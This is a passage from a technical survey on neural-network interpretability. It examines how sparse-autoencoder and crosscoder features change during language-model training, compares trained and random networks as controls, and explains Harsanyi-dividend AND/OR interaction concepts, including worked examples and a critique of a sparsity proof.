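The two methods probably err in opposite directions. Matching counts a feature as surviving from step 1,000 to the end only if it is matched five times in a row. If each match has an 80% chance of success, a feature that does persist is counted only about a third of the time. Narrow features are especially likely to be missed, because some respond to as few as 100 of the 20,000 tokens, so small differences between dictionaries can prevent a match. A crosscoder is biased toward treating similar features at different checkpoints as the same feature, because its training favors using one entry over two. Ge and colleagues argue correctly that merging unrelated features would harm the reconstruction, but distinct features that resemble each other are harder to keep apart.

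Stecher and colleagues also identified features they could follow through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Of the 51 such features in the smaller model, 73% already existed at step 1,000, as did 59% of the 49 in the larger model. They conclude that a lasting scaffold forms early. But a feature must appear by step 40,000 to qualify, so the criterion favours early features. With a stricter criterion of all six checkpoints, 100% existed at step 1,000, necessarily, because step 1,000 is one of the six.

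When features disappear from an autoencoder's dictionary during a model's training, the model may not have lost the information they represented. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. Stecher and colleagues traced the drop to the layer's activations collapsing towards a few dimensions, a shape that a TopK autoencoder describes badly. By the end, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average.

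The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. When He and colleagues fitted their crosscoder to all 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. The early-peaking features therefore mostly describe the output layer when it was still close to random.

### When a feature starts to affect the output

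A feature can be present long before the model uses it, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributes to subject–verb agreement. After the words "The octopi", for example, a model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". They scored each model by the log probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. A feature's *indirect effect* is how much this score rises when the feature's strength is set to zero. Zeroing all 16,384 features one at a time would be slow, so they estimated the effects together from gradients at ten points between zero and each feature's actual strength.

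They studied three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. For each, they chose four checkpoints at which accuracy or activations had changed markedly. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens (roughly step 64) to over 90% after 4 billion (step 2,000), then stayed level until the end. To see when a feature matters most, they divided the absolute size of its effect at one checkpoint by the total over the checkpoints they compared. Four of Pythia's features show how varied the results are:

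| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features tied to particular word pieces mattered most early in training, and features for grammatical classes mattered later. This change continued after accuracy had levelled off, so a model can replace the features it relies on without a visible change in accuracy. BLOOM's early features were often specific to one language, while later ones covered several, such as a feature for relative pronouns that responds to both "que" and "who". Languages written in Latin script came to share more of their ten most important features. The features Hindi shared with other languages were mostly for punctuation.

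Bayazit and colleagues then removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time and compared the real effects at pairs of checkpoints. The ranking from their measure closely matched the ranking by real effects, with an average correlation of 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. The relative decoder norm averaged 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo, and its correlation was only 0.32 on one task early in Pythia's training. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, which was used to choose the features, but it shows that the decoder norm can be a poor guide to when a feature begins to matter. The new measure also ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does harm at another appears to have the same role at both.

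The larger problem is that every indirect effect passes through the output layer, which is still learning. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues could tell almost without error from the final activations at step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural, yet the model itself did no better than chance at choosing the verb. They also fed one checkpoint's activations to another checkpoint's output layer. In Pythia-1B, replacing the step-256 output layer with the step-1,000 one reduced the next-token loss on the step-256 activations by 1.50 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The early activations therefore contained information that the early output layer could not express. But no output layer from an intermediate checkpoint did better than chance at verb choice on Pythia-6.9B's step-512 activations, so for that task the activations had to change too.

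He and colleagues then trained small models with 31 million parameters, varying the learning rate of the output layer. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the time the output layer's features took to peak, from step 128 to 64 to 32. When the output layer learned slowly, the gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed closed later. The final losses were nearly the same. How early a feature starts to matter may therefore depend partly on the learning rate of a different component.

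### What reconstruction misses and ablation reveals

A simple test of a dictionary is to replace the model's activations with their reconstruction and measure how much worse its predictions become. When Bayazit and colleagues did this with their Pythia crosscoder, the replacement raised next-token loss by 0.03 nats after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.16 after 4 billion and 0.54 at the end. Part of the increase arises because a weak model's predictions are already poor and have less room to get worse. But a rise of 0.54 nats means that the finished model typically gives the correct token only 58% of the probability it gave before. The features therefore leave out something the finished model uses to make predictions, and the list of features doesn't show what it is.

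Reconstructing activations may not be the right goal. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) compared it with preserving the model's predictions, at eight checkpoints of seven language models. They split the activations into components by four standard methods, none of them a sparse autoencoder, and selected components under a fixed penalty on the number kept. They kept 73% of the components when selecting for reconstruction, but only 6.6% when selecting to preserve predictions. The smaller selection lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, although the resulting activations missed about 96% of the original variation, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A dictionary trained only to reconstruct may therefore use many of its entries for variation that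 has little effect on the output.

Removing features tests more directly whether they affect the model's output. Ge and colleagues studied sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which a phrase separates the subject from the verb. Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase. Different features contributed most at different stages of training. Removing a few tens of the 98,304 features destroyed the model's performance, while keeping only a similar number largely preserved it. The features therefore affect the output on this task, but the task and the models are simple.

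Stecher and colleagues removed groups of features from four layers at once. They compared the long-lived features with two groups of about the same size. One contained shorter-lived features that, like the long-lived ones, respond wherever many other features do. The other contained features whose responses don't cover those of any other feature. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

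| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Shorter-lived, covering many others | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Covering no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The long-lived features clearly matter most in the larger model. In the smaller one, their interval overlaps that of the shorter-lived group, so the evidence that lifespan itself matters is weaker.

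The results make it harder to read the features as concepts, because the long-lived features that people can understand in Pythia-160M had almost no effect on its loss. An automatic labelling tool described 32 of the 51 long-lived features with high or medium confidence, mostly as word endings and phrases that structure a text. Removing all 32 raised the loss by 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised it by 0.91 nats.

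It is also unclear how much of the sparsity is a finding about the network, since the dictionary's settings affect it. A TopK autoencoder with k = 32 uses at most 32 features per token, even when the input is pure noise. With a sparsity penalty, the number depends on the penalty's weight, λ. Even with the same penalty, Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders used between 88 and 227 features per token, depending on the model and checkpoints. Sparsity is informative only if a dictionary reconstructs a network's activations better than it reconstructs a suitable comparison with the same number of active features.

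### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Stecher and colleagues counted 3,327 active features in the untrained Pythia-160M and 2,408 at the end of training, so a large number of features is not a sign of learning.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison systematically in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before training, and on copies with weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread. A language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to judge whether the feature responds to highlighted tokens. The scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks for Pythia-6.9B, but the smallest trained models scored higher than their random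 versions. In a further control, each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

This control suggests that the other scores arise because a random network still treats the same token in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature for "vans" and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues also show why a layer of random weights may preserve sparse structure. If x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …, so the features of the text keep their strengths and only their directions change. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with nonlinearities may also make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the results in transformers.

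Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random networks, in how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts, whereas features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The shift from word pieces to grammatical classes that Bayazit and colleagues found is therefore better evidence of learning than good descriptions alone. In that study, people described the features without seeing when each one mattered, so they are less likely to have found the pattern because they expected it.

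*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the types explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most common features, so a rare concept could be present in a network for a long time without any autoencoder recovering it.

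They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. These performed almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

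The "near random" rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to learn a good deal. When the directions were completely fixed, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Training the dictionary therefore does help, but the usual tests hardly distinguish a dictionary that contains the network's own directions from one that contains nearby random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that sparse autoencoders fail.

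Given these controls, a list of well-described features from step 1,000 is not evidence that the network has learned them, because the untrained network at step 0 would produce such a list too. Ge and colleagues' result is stronger, since their crosscoders include step 0 and separate the features that already exist there from those that form later. But their growth curves come from a dictionary that nobody has compared with a random one. Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders and do not assume that their numbers apply to them. A crosscoder whose directions stay random, with only their lengths free to change, would show how much each curve depends on finding the right feature.

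## How is a concept defined as an interaction between inputs?

An analyst calculates interactions from the network's own outputs, without training a second model. This largely avoids a problem with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries may describe only the autoencoder and not the network. The analyst must still decide which output to explain and what it means to remove part of an input.

The calculation comes from cooperative game theory, which studies players who form groups, or coalitions, to earn a joint payoff. In 1963, the economist John Harsanyi worked out how much a coalition adds beyond what the smaller coalitions inside it already provide. This amount, called the *Harsanyi dividend*, is the coalition's payoff minus the dividends of all those smaller coalitions.

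*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the dividend to describe what a neural network has learned. The players are the parts of one input, such as the words of a sentence. A coalition's payoff is the output score *v* when the coalition's words stay in the sentence and baseline values replace the other words. The dividend of a set of words is the effect of their interaction. Quanshi Zhang's group has developed this approach since 2021, and its papers also call the interactions "causal patterns", "interaction primitives" or, as in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025), "inference patterns".

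### The formula and its alternating signs

Let N be the set of all n parts of an input and S any subset of them. Write v(S) for the network's output when the parts in S are present and all others are masked. The interaction effect of S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of parts in S, and the subsets include S itself and the empty set ∅. For one, two and three parts, the formula gives

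I(1) = v(1) − v(∅)

I(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

I(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅)

The signs alternate to correct for double counting. To isolate the effect of three parts acting together, the formula must subtract the effect of every smaller set exactly once. Subtracting the outputs for the three pairs removes each pair's effect once, but it removes each single part's effect twice, because every part belongs to two pairs. Adding back the outputs for the single parts corrects this. These steps subtract the output for the empty set three times and add it back three times, so the formula must still subtract it once.

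The number of parts in S is the *order* of the interaction. Researchers use it to measure complexity, but it doesn't measure how hard the pattern is for a person to understand. Most possible interactions have an order near the middle of the range. With ten parts, for example, there are 10 possible interactions of order 1, 252 of order 5 and one of order 10.

### A worked example

A language model should complete the earlier "green hand in painting" sentence with "beginner". In this example, the analyst masks only "green", "hand" and "painting". The outputs below are invented and scaled so that the score is 0 when all three words are masked.

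| Words present | Output v | Interaction effect I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| green | 1 | 1 |
| hand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| painting | 0 | 0 |
| green, hand | 3 | 1.5 |
| green, painting | 1 | 0 |
| hand, painting | 0.5 | 0 |
| green, hand, painting | 3.2 | 0.2 |

"Green" and "hand" raise the score by 1 and 0.5 separately but by 3 together, so their interaction effect is 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. "Painting" adds nothing alone or with just one of the other words. With both, it raises the score from 3 to 3.2, so the interaction effect of all three words is 3.2 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 0.2. This is also how much "painting" changes the interaction between the other two words. With "painting" present throughout, that interaction is 3.2 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.7, compared with 1.5 without it.

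The effects add up to the full output, 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 3.2. For a masked sentence, the output is the sum of the effects of only those sets whose words are all present. With "painting" masked, that is 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.

Ren and colleagues report real effects for the phrase "not very smart", from a small recurrent network that classifies the sentiment of sentences:

| Words | Effect on positive sentiment |
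|---|---|
| smart | 6.57 |
| not | 0.94 |
| very | −0.20 |
| not, smart | −13.48 |
| not, very | −12.83 |
| very, smart | 3.72 |
| not, very, smart | 0.84 |

"Not" has little effect alone, but its interaction with "smart" outweighs the positive effect of "smart". Together, the two words lower the score by about 6, which looks like negation. The −12.83 for "not very" is harder to interpret, since that pair has no clear sentiment without an adjective.

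Ren and colleagues found the same seven effects in "it's just not very smart" and "he is just not very smart". This would happen whatever the network had learned, because the formula for I(S) uses only inputs in which everything outside S is masked, and with those words masked, the two sentences are the same input. Word order still matters because the remaining words keep their positions, so an interaction is a set of words in particular positions. For example, the interaction between "it", "just", "not" and "very" has an effect of −1.51 in "it's just not very smart" and 5.91 in "it's not just very smart".

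### Why the effects reproduce every masked output

The worked example illustrates *universal matching*: for every set S of parts that remain, the effects of all its subsets add up to v(S). A short proof shows that this holds for any function. Replace each effect in the sum by its formula:

Σ I(T), over T ⊆ S, = Σ Σ (−1)^(|T|−|L|) v(L), over L ⊆ T ⊆ S

Now collect the terms that contain the same output v(L). Each T that contains L and lies within S contributes one of them. If L = S, the only such T is S itself, and the coefficient is 1. If L is smaller, let d be the number of parts in S but not in L. A set T can add any m of these d parts to L, with sign (−1)^m, so the coefficient is

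Σ C(d, m) (−1)^m, over m from 0 to d, = (1 − 1)^d = 0

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m parts out of d. Every output except v(S) cancels, which completes the proof. Mathematicians call this step *Möbius inversion*. It converts a table of totals into a table of increments, much as subtracting neighbouring entries recovers monthly sales from a running annual total.

Only one set of effects can match all the outputs in this way. The empty set fixes I(∅) = v(∅). Each single part then gives an equation with one unknown. Once those are solved, so does each pair, and so on up to N. Ren and colleagues therefore call the dividend the only faithful measure of AND interactions. By "faithful" they mean only that the effects match the outputs on masked inputs.

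Uniqueness also makes the dividend easy to check on functions with known structure. If each x is 1 when a part is present and 0 when it is masked, then x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆ contains three AND interactions, one for each product. Ren and colleagues generated 100 such functions, each with 10 inputs and between 10 and 100 terms. The strongest dividends always matched the right terms exactly. An older measure from game theory, the *Shapley interaction index*, scored 0.61 for overlap with the right terms, where 1 is perfect. The dividend was almost bound to score higher, because the test defines the right answer as the products, and the dividends of such a function are the coefficients of its products.

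### The link to Shapley values

Many explanations of neural networks give each part of the input a single importance score. A common choice is the *Shapley value*, another idea from game theory. If the players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the change in payoff when it joins, averaged over all possible orders.

Dividends give the same result more simply. An interaction produces its effect only when its last member arrives, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last. On average, each of its |S| members therefore receives an equal share, I(S)/|S|. The Shapley value φ(i) of part i is the sum of its shares:

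φ(i) = Σ I(S)/|S|, over all S that contain i

For the words in the worked example, this gives

φ(green) = 1 + 1.5/2 + 0.2/3 ≈ 1.82

φ(hand) = 0.5 + 1.5/2 + 0.2/3 ≈ 1.32

φ(painting) = 0.2/3 ≈ 0.07

These also add up to 3.2, apart from rounding, but they no longer show that "green" and "hand" work as a pair. More can be lost when effects have opposite signs. If "not very smart" is a game with three players, "very" has almost no effect alone and strengthens "smart". Its interaction with "not" still gives it a Shapley value of about −4.5, which makes it look like a negative word.

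*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes a network whose internal units each compute one AND interaction, so that a single run gives both the prediction and the exact Shapley values. In an ordinary network, the exact values require a run for every masked version of the input. The design also shows that for an interaction to have a location inside a network, some unit must depend only on the parts in S and switch off when any one of them is masked.

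The Shapley interaction index divides effects in a similar way, but treats a chosen group as one player. In the worked example, it gives "green" and "painting" an interaction of 0.1, half of the three-word effect, even though their dividend is 0 because the two words add nothing as a pair.

### Why researchers added OR interactions

AND interactions can describe any function, but sometimes awkwardly. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either adjective is enough to make the review negative. If the score falls by 2 when at least one of them is present, and no further when both are, the AND effects are −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing" and +2 for the pair. The +2 is arithmetically correct, but it seems to show that the two complaints together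 express something positive. A single OR interaction with an effect of −2 describes the same behaviour more clearly.

The number of extra terms grows quickly. An OR over m parts equals 1 if any of them is present, which one can write as

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₘ)

Multiplying out the brackets gives one product for every non-empty subset of the m parts. The coefficient is +1 for subsets with an odd number of parts and −1 for those with an even number. One OR therefore becomes 2^m − 1 AND terms, which is 3 for two parts, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten. All these terms are equally strong, so a simple OR rule can look very complicated when it is written with AND terms alone.

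The group developed OR interactions while studying a network that plays the board game Go. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) treats the stones as inputs and justifies the extension by the more complex logic of the game. The OR effect of a non-empty set S is

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T), summed over all subsets T of S

N∖T means that every part except those in T is present. The formula is the AND formula with presence and absence exchanged and the sign reversed, because an OR is false only when all its parts are absent, just as an AND is true only when all its parts are present.

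Universal matching carries over. Applied to the exchanged game, the earlier proof shows that v(S) equals v(N) minus the OR effects of all non-empty sets that have no member in S. With S empty, v(∅) equals v(N) minus all the OR effects. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ I_or(T), over all T that share at least one part with S

An AND interaction is measured with everything outside the set masked, so a single word's AND effect is the change when it appears without the others. An OR interaction is measured with everything outside the set present, so a single word's OR effect is the change when only that word is masked. In the worked example, "green" has an AND effect of 1 but an OR effect of 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7, and both are correct because they measure different changes.

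### Splitting the output into AND and OR parts

A network may contain both kinds of relationship, so Li and Zhang divide its output into two parts. For each masked input, they write

v_and(S) = ½v(S) + γ(S) and v_or(S) = ½v(S) − γ(S)

where γ(S) is a number they are free to choose. They then calculate AND effects from the first part and OR effects from the second. Together, the effects match the output whatever the values of γ, because the two parts always add up to v. Universal matching therefore can't determine the split, and the analyst needs another criterion.

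Li and Zhang choose the split with the smallest total absolute effect:

minimise Σ |I_and(S)| + Σ |I_or(S)|

Minimising the total absolute effect is a standard way to favour explanations with many zeros, and the group justifies it by Occam's razor. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, illustrate the choice with a function that adds three ANDs and one OR over two parts. An explanation that uses both ANDs and ORs needs four interactions, each with effect 1. An explanation that uses only ANDs needs six, because the OR becomes two single effects and one negative pair. The total absolute effect is 4 for the mixed explanation and 6 for the AND-only one, so the criterion selects the simpler, mixed explanation.

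It also rejects a pure OR explanation of the "green hand" example. That explanation would need seven non-zero effects with a total absolute size of 7.4, compared with four effects and a total of 3.2 for the AND explanation. However, the AND explanation is not the only one with a total of 3.2. For any two parts,

x₁ + x₂ = (x₁ OR x₂) + (x₁ AND x₂)

Both sides have two terms and the same total, so an analyst can subtract 0.5 from each of the separate effects of "green" and "hand", then introduce an OR effect of 0.5 and add 0.5 to the AND effect. The effects are now 0.5 for "green", 0.5 for "green OR hand", 2 for "green AND hand" and 0.2 for all three words. There are still four effects, which total 3.2 and match all eight outputs. The solution the computer finds determines whether the main concept has a strength of 1.5 or 2, and whether "hand" has an effect of its own.

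The problem also occurs in practice. Chen and colleagues ran the minimisation twice on the same sentence and the same language model, BERT, with different starting values of γ. They kept the 100 strongest interactions of each type from each run, and only 21% were the same. They attribute the difference to separate local minima with similar totals, but the objective is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. The difference more likely comes from ties like the one above or from searches that stop before they reach the minimum. In either case, two analysts can get different lists of concepts from the same network without making a mistake. Chen and colleagues respond by extracting interactions from several networks at once and favouring those the networks share.

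Small irregularities in the network's output can grow in the calculation, because the effect of a set of order k combines 2^k outputs. If each output contains independent noise with variance σ², the noise in the effect has variance 2^k σ². At order 10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes 0.32. Li and Zhang therefore also let the minimisation change each output by up to 5% of |v(N) − v(∅)| if this makes the explanation more concise. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* uses a limit of 2%.

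This allowance makes the match approximate and can remove real effects as well as noise. In the worked example, 5% is 0.16. Lowering the full output from 3.2 to 3.04 would reduce the three-word interaction from 0.2 to 0.04 without changing any other AND effect. The minimisation may make this change because it reduces the total.

### What the analyst has to choose

Even with the method fixed, the results depend on several choices. The first is which output to analyze. Most of the group's papers use the log odds of the correct answer. Using its probability instead can create interactions that are absent on the log-odds scale. Suppose the log odds are −4 with two words masked, and each word adds 2 regardless of the other, so there is no interaction on this scale. The probabilities are about 0.02 with neither word, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both, which gives an interaction of 0.28.

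Papers therefore need to report the output accurately. Ren and colleagues say their sentiment network outputs the probability of a positive sentiment, but a two-word effect on a probability always lies between −2 and 2. Their value of −13.48 for "not" and "smart" must come from an unbounded score, perhaps the log odds.

The analyst also decides what counts as a part and what replaces it. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* uses these settings:

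| Input | Parts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 10 patches chosen at random from the central 36 of an 8 × 8 grid | Zero, applied to activations in an early layer |
| Sentence | 10 words chosen at random, without punctuation or very common words | The model's special token for a masked word |
| 3D point cloud | 10 of 30 clusters of points | The centre of the cluster |

Analysts usually divide an input into about ten parts, because they need the network's output for every subset of parts, and n parts require 2ⁿ runs. At a thousand runs per second, ten parts take about one second (1,024 runs), twenty take 17 minutes (about a million runs) and thirty take 12 days (about a billion runs). In that study, calculating all the interactions for one input with ten parts takes 35 to 40 seconds, including the search for a split. The study uses 50 test inputs for each network, so each checkpoint takes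 about half an hour. Ren and colleagues reduce the number of parts by hand in some experiments, for example by dividing each handwritten digit into eight connected pieces.

The analyst masks only the chosen parts and leaves the rest of the input in place, so the "empty" image in the table still contains 54 of its 64 patches. An interaction between two patches is therefore measured with those 54 present, and a different random choice of ten could change it. Words that aren't chosen can't appear in any interaction. Many standard lists of very common words include "not", so an analyst who excludes the words on such a list would miss the interaction in "not smart".

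The choice of baseline affects which concepts can be found. Ren and colleagues list averages, zeros and blurring as common options, and describe the best choice as an open problem. If a part of the input already equals its baseline, masking it changes nothing, so every interaction that contains it has an effect of zero. With black as the baseline, for instance, the black background around a handwritten digit can't belong to any concept, even if the network relies on the empty space to distinguish a 3 from an 8. For images, the masking is applied at an early layer, so the interactions explain only the part of the network after that layer.

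Ren and colleagues also adjust the baseline to make the interactions sparser. They start from the average value of each part and search within a tenth of a standard deviation of it for values that reduce the total absolute effect. Universal matching holds for every baseline, so the search can't harm the match. But some of the resulting sparsity comes from the search and not from the network.

Finally, the analyst needs a threshold to separate *salient* interactions from those small enough to ignore. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* sets it at 3% of the average difference between the outputs for the full and the masked input. If that average is 3.2, the threshold is 0.096, and all four non-zero effects in the worked example are salient. Chen and colleagues keep a fixed number of the strongest effects, such as 100, for every network. In one experiment, Ren and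 colleagues use the smallest set that explains at least 70% of the output. They calculate this share by dividing the total absolute size of the effects they keep by the same total plus the size of the unexplained remainder. In the worked example, this rule keeps only "green AND hand" and "green", which contribute 2.5 and leave 0.7 unexplained, a share of 78%. With only these two, the explanation predicts a score of 0 when "hand" is the only word present, although the network's output is 0.5.

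## Are a trained network's interactions sparse, and why?

Universal matching holds for any function, so it is not evidence that a network has learned concepts. The claim that a trained network needs only a few interactions is falsifiable. With ten input parts, there are 1,024 possible AND effects (counting the empty set), or 2,048 effects if the analyst splits the output into AND and OR parts. Three papers from Quanshi Zhang's group count how many are salient. Jie Ren is first author of the one that applied the Harsanyi dividend to neural networks, and Qihan Ren is first author of the one that sets out to prove sparsity.

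| Paper | Networks | Possible effects | Which effects count | Number per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jie Ren and colleagues | Small networks for text, images and tables | 2ⁿ for n parts | The strongest, enough to approximate the output | 10 to 100 for most networks |
| Qihan Ren and colleagues | Three language models | 1,024 | Those above 5% of the strongest | 29 to 51 on average |
| Qihan Ren and colleagues | A small network for tabular data | 1,024 | Those above 10% of the strongest | 54 on average |
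| Zhang and colleagues | Image classifiers and language models; one classifier of 3D shapes | 2,048; 1,024 for 3D shapes | Those above 2% of the average change in output when all parts are masked | 10.2 to 79.1, averaged for each model |

In the last three rows, about 5% or fewer of the possible effects are salient. The counts are not directly comparable, because each row uses a different threshold. They also vary a lot around their averages. For the language model OPT-1.3B, the mean is 29 and the standard deviation is 52, so some sentences must have far more salient interactions than the average.

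A low count can also be misleading. A thousand effects, each 4% as strong as the strongest, would all fall below a 5% threshold, yet together they could be 40 times as strong as the strongest one. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the 100 strongest effects, added a constant, and predicted the network's output on every masked version of each input. R² was 0.997 on average, so the discarded effects hardly matter even in combination. It would help to know the R² for the ten single-part effects alone, since they would be enough to give an R² of 1 for a network that only added up its inputs. Zhang and colleagues also found roughly the same sparsity in language models with 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, so it does not seem to be a by-product of model size.

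### A proof from three conditions

Qihan Ren and colleagues looked for conditions under which a network of any architecture must have sparse interactions. They work with ū(m), the average output over all masked versions that keep exactly m of the n parts, minus the output when everything is masked. They assume that:

1. No interaction involves more than M parts, where M is less than n.
2. ū(m) never falls as m rises.
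3. For some positive number p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

The first condition holds if the output has no non-zero derivatives above order M, because the effect of an interaction among k parts is the sum of the Taylor series terms that involve exactly those parts, and each such term needs a derivative of order k or higher. The paper also argues that real networks rarely learn an AND over, for example, 100 parts, because masking any one of them would switch it off. Under the second condition, the network becomes more confident, on average, as it receives more of the input. The third limits how quickly confidence may drop when parts are missing. If p = 1, a network given half of the parts must keep at least half of its score, and if p = 2, at least a quarter.

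The proof adds up the effects of all interactions of order k and calls the sum A(k). If someone picks m of the n parts at random, the selection includes any given set of k parts with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k). The average output is therefore

ū(m) = Σ A(k) · C(m, k)/C(n, k), over k from 1 to M

In the "green hand" example, the interactions of the three single words add up to 1.5, those of the three pairs also add up to 1.5, and the interaction of the full set is 0.2. A random choice of two words includes a given word with probability 2/3 and a given pair with probability 1/3. The formula therefore gives ū(2) = 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.5 = 1.5, which matches the average of the outputs 3, 1 and 0.5.

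The second and third conditions keep every ū(m) between 0 and n^p · ū(1). Qihan Ren and colleagues infer that A(k) is at most on the order of n^(p+δ) · ū(1), where δ is a correction that depends on the network.

The last step turns this sum into a count. Positive and negative effects can cancel inside A(k), so the proof defines η(k) as A(k) divided by the total of the absolute effects at order k. For example, effects of 5 and −4 add up to 1 but have a total size of 9, so η is 1/9. If R(k) interactions of order k have an absolute effect of at least τ, their total size is at least τ · R(k), and therefore

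R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|)

The bound is useful when there is little cancellation and η is close to 1 or −1, but it can become enormous when cancellation is nearly complete and η is close to 0. Qihan Ren and colleagues acknowledge this but say the bound stays far below the number of possible sets unless η is exponentially small.

### What the checks establish

They tested the conditions on sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, with ten words of each sentence as the parts.

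| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet the second condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient interactions in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient interactions in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

For the network trained on tabular data, the bound was 229 salient interactions and the actual count was 54. Sentences that break the second condition have roughly one and a half to two times as many salient interactions, which is still few out of 1,024. The condition is therefore not necessary for sparsity, though the two seem related.

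The percentages in the first row apply only to selected sentences. Qihan Ren and colleagues discarded every sentence for which the model predicted a very common word such as "the". They also discarded sentences where unmasking all ten words raised the log odds by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. This second filter removes many of the sentences in which the average output would not rise, so the percentages are probably lower in ordinary text.

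The evidence for the first condition has a similar weakness. Plots for the three models show high-order effects close to zero, but only after a split into AND and OR parts and the removal of small irregularities in the output. The counts in the table come from AND effects alone.

The comparison with the bound is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real counts could not have exceeded it. By the definition of η(k), |A(k)|/|η(k)| is the total absolute effect at order k. The bound is this total divided by the threshold, and the number of interactions with absolute effects above the threshold can never be larger than that. This is true even for a network with random weights. The bound can also be very loose. In the "green hand" example, the total is 3.2 and the threshold is 5% of 1.5, or 0.075, so the bound allows up to 42 interactions, although three words have only seven non-empty subsets.

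The theorem can explain sparsity only if the three conditions limit A(k) and η(k) before anyone calculates the interactions, and they do so only weakly. The check used M = 9 with ten words, so the first condition excluded only one of 1,024 sets. δ also has no fixed upper limit.

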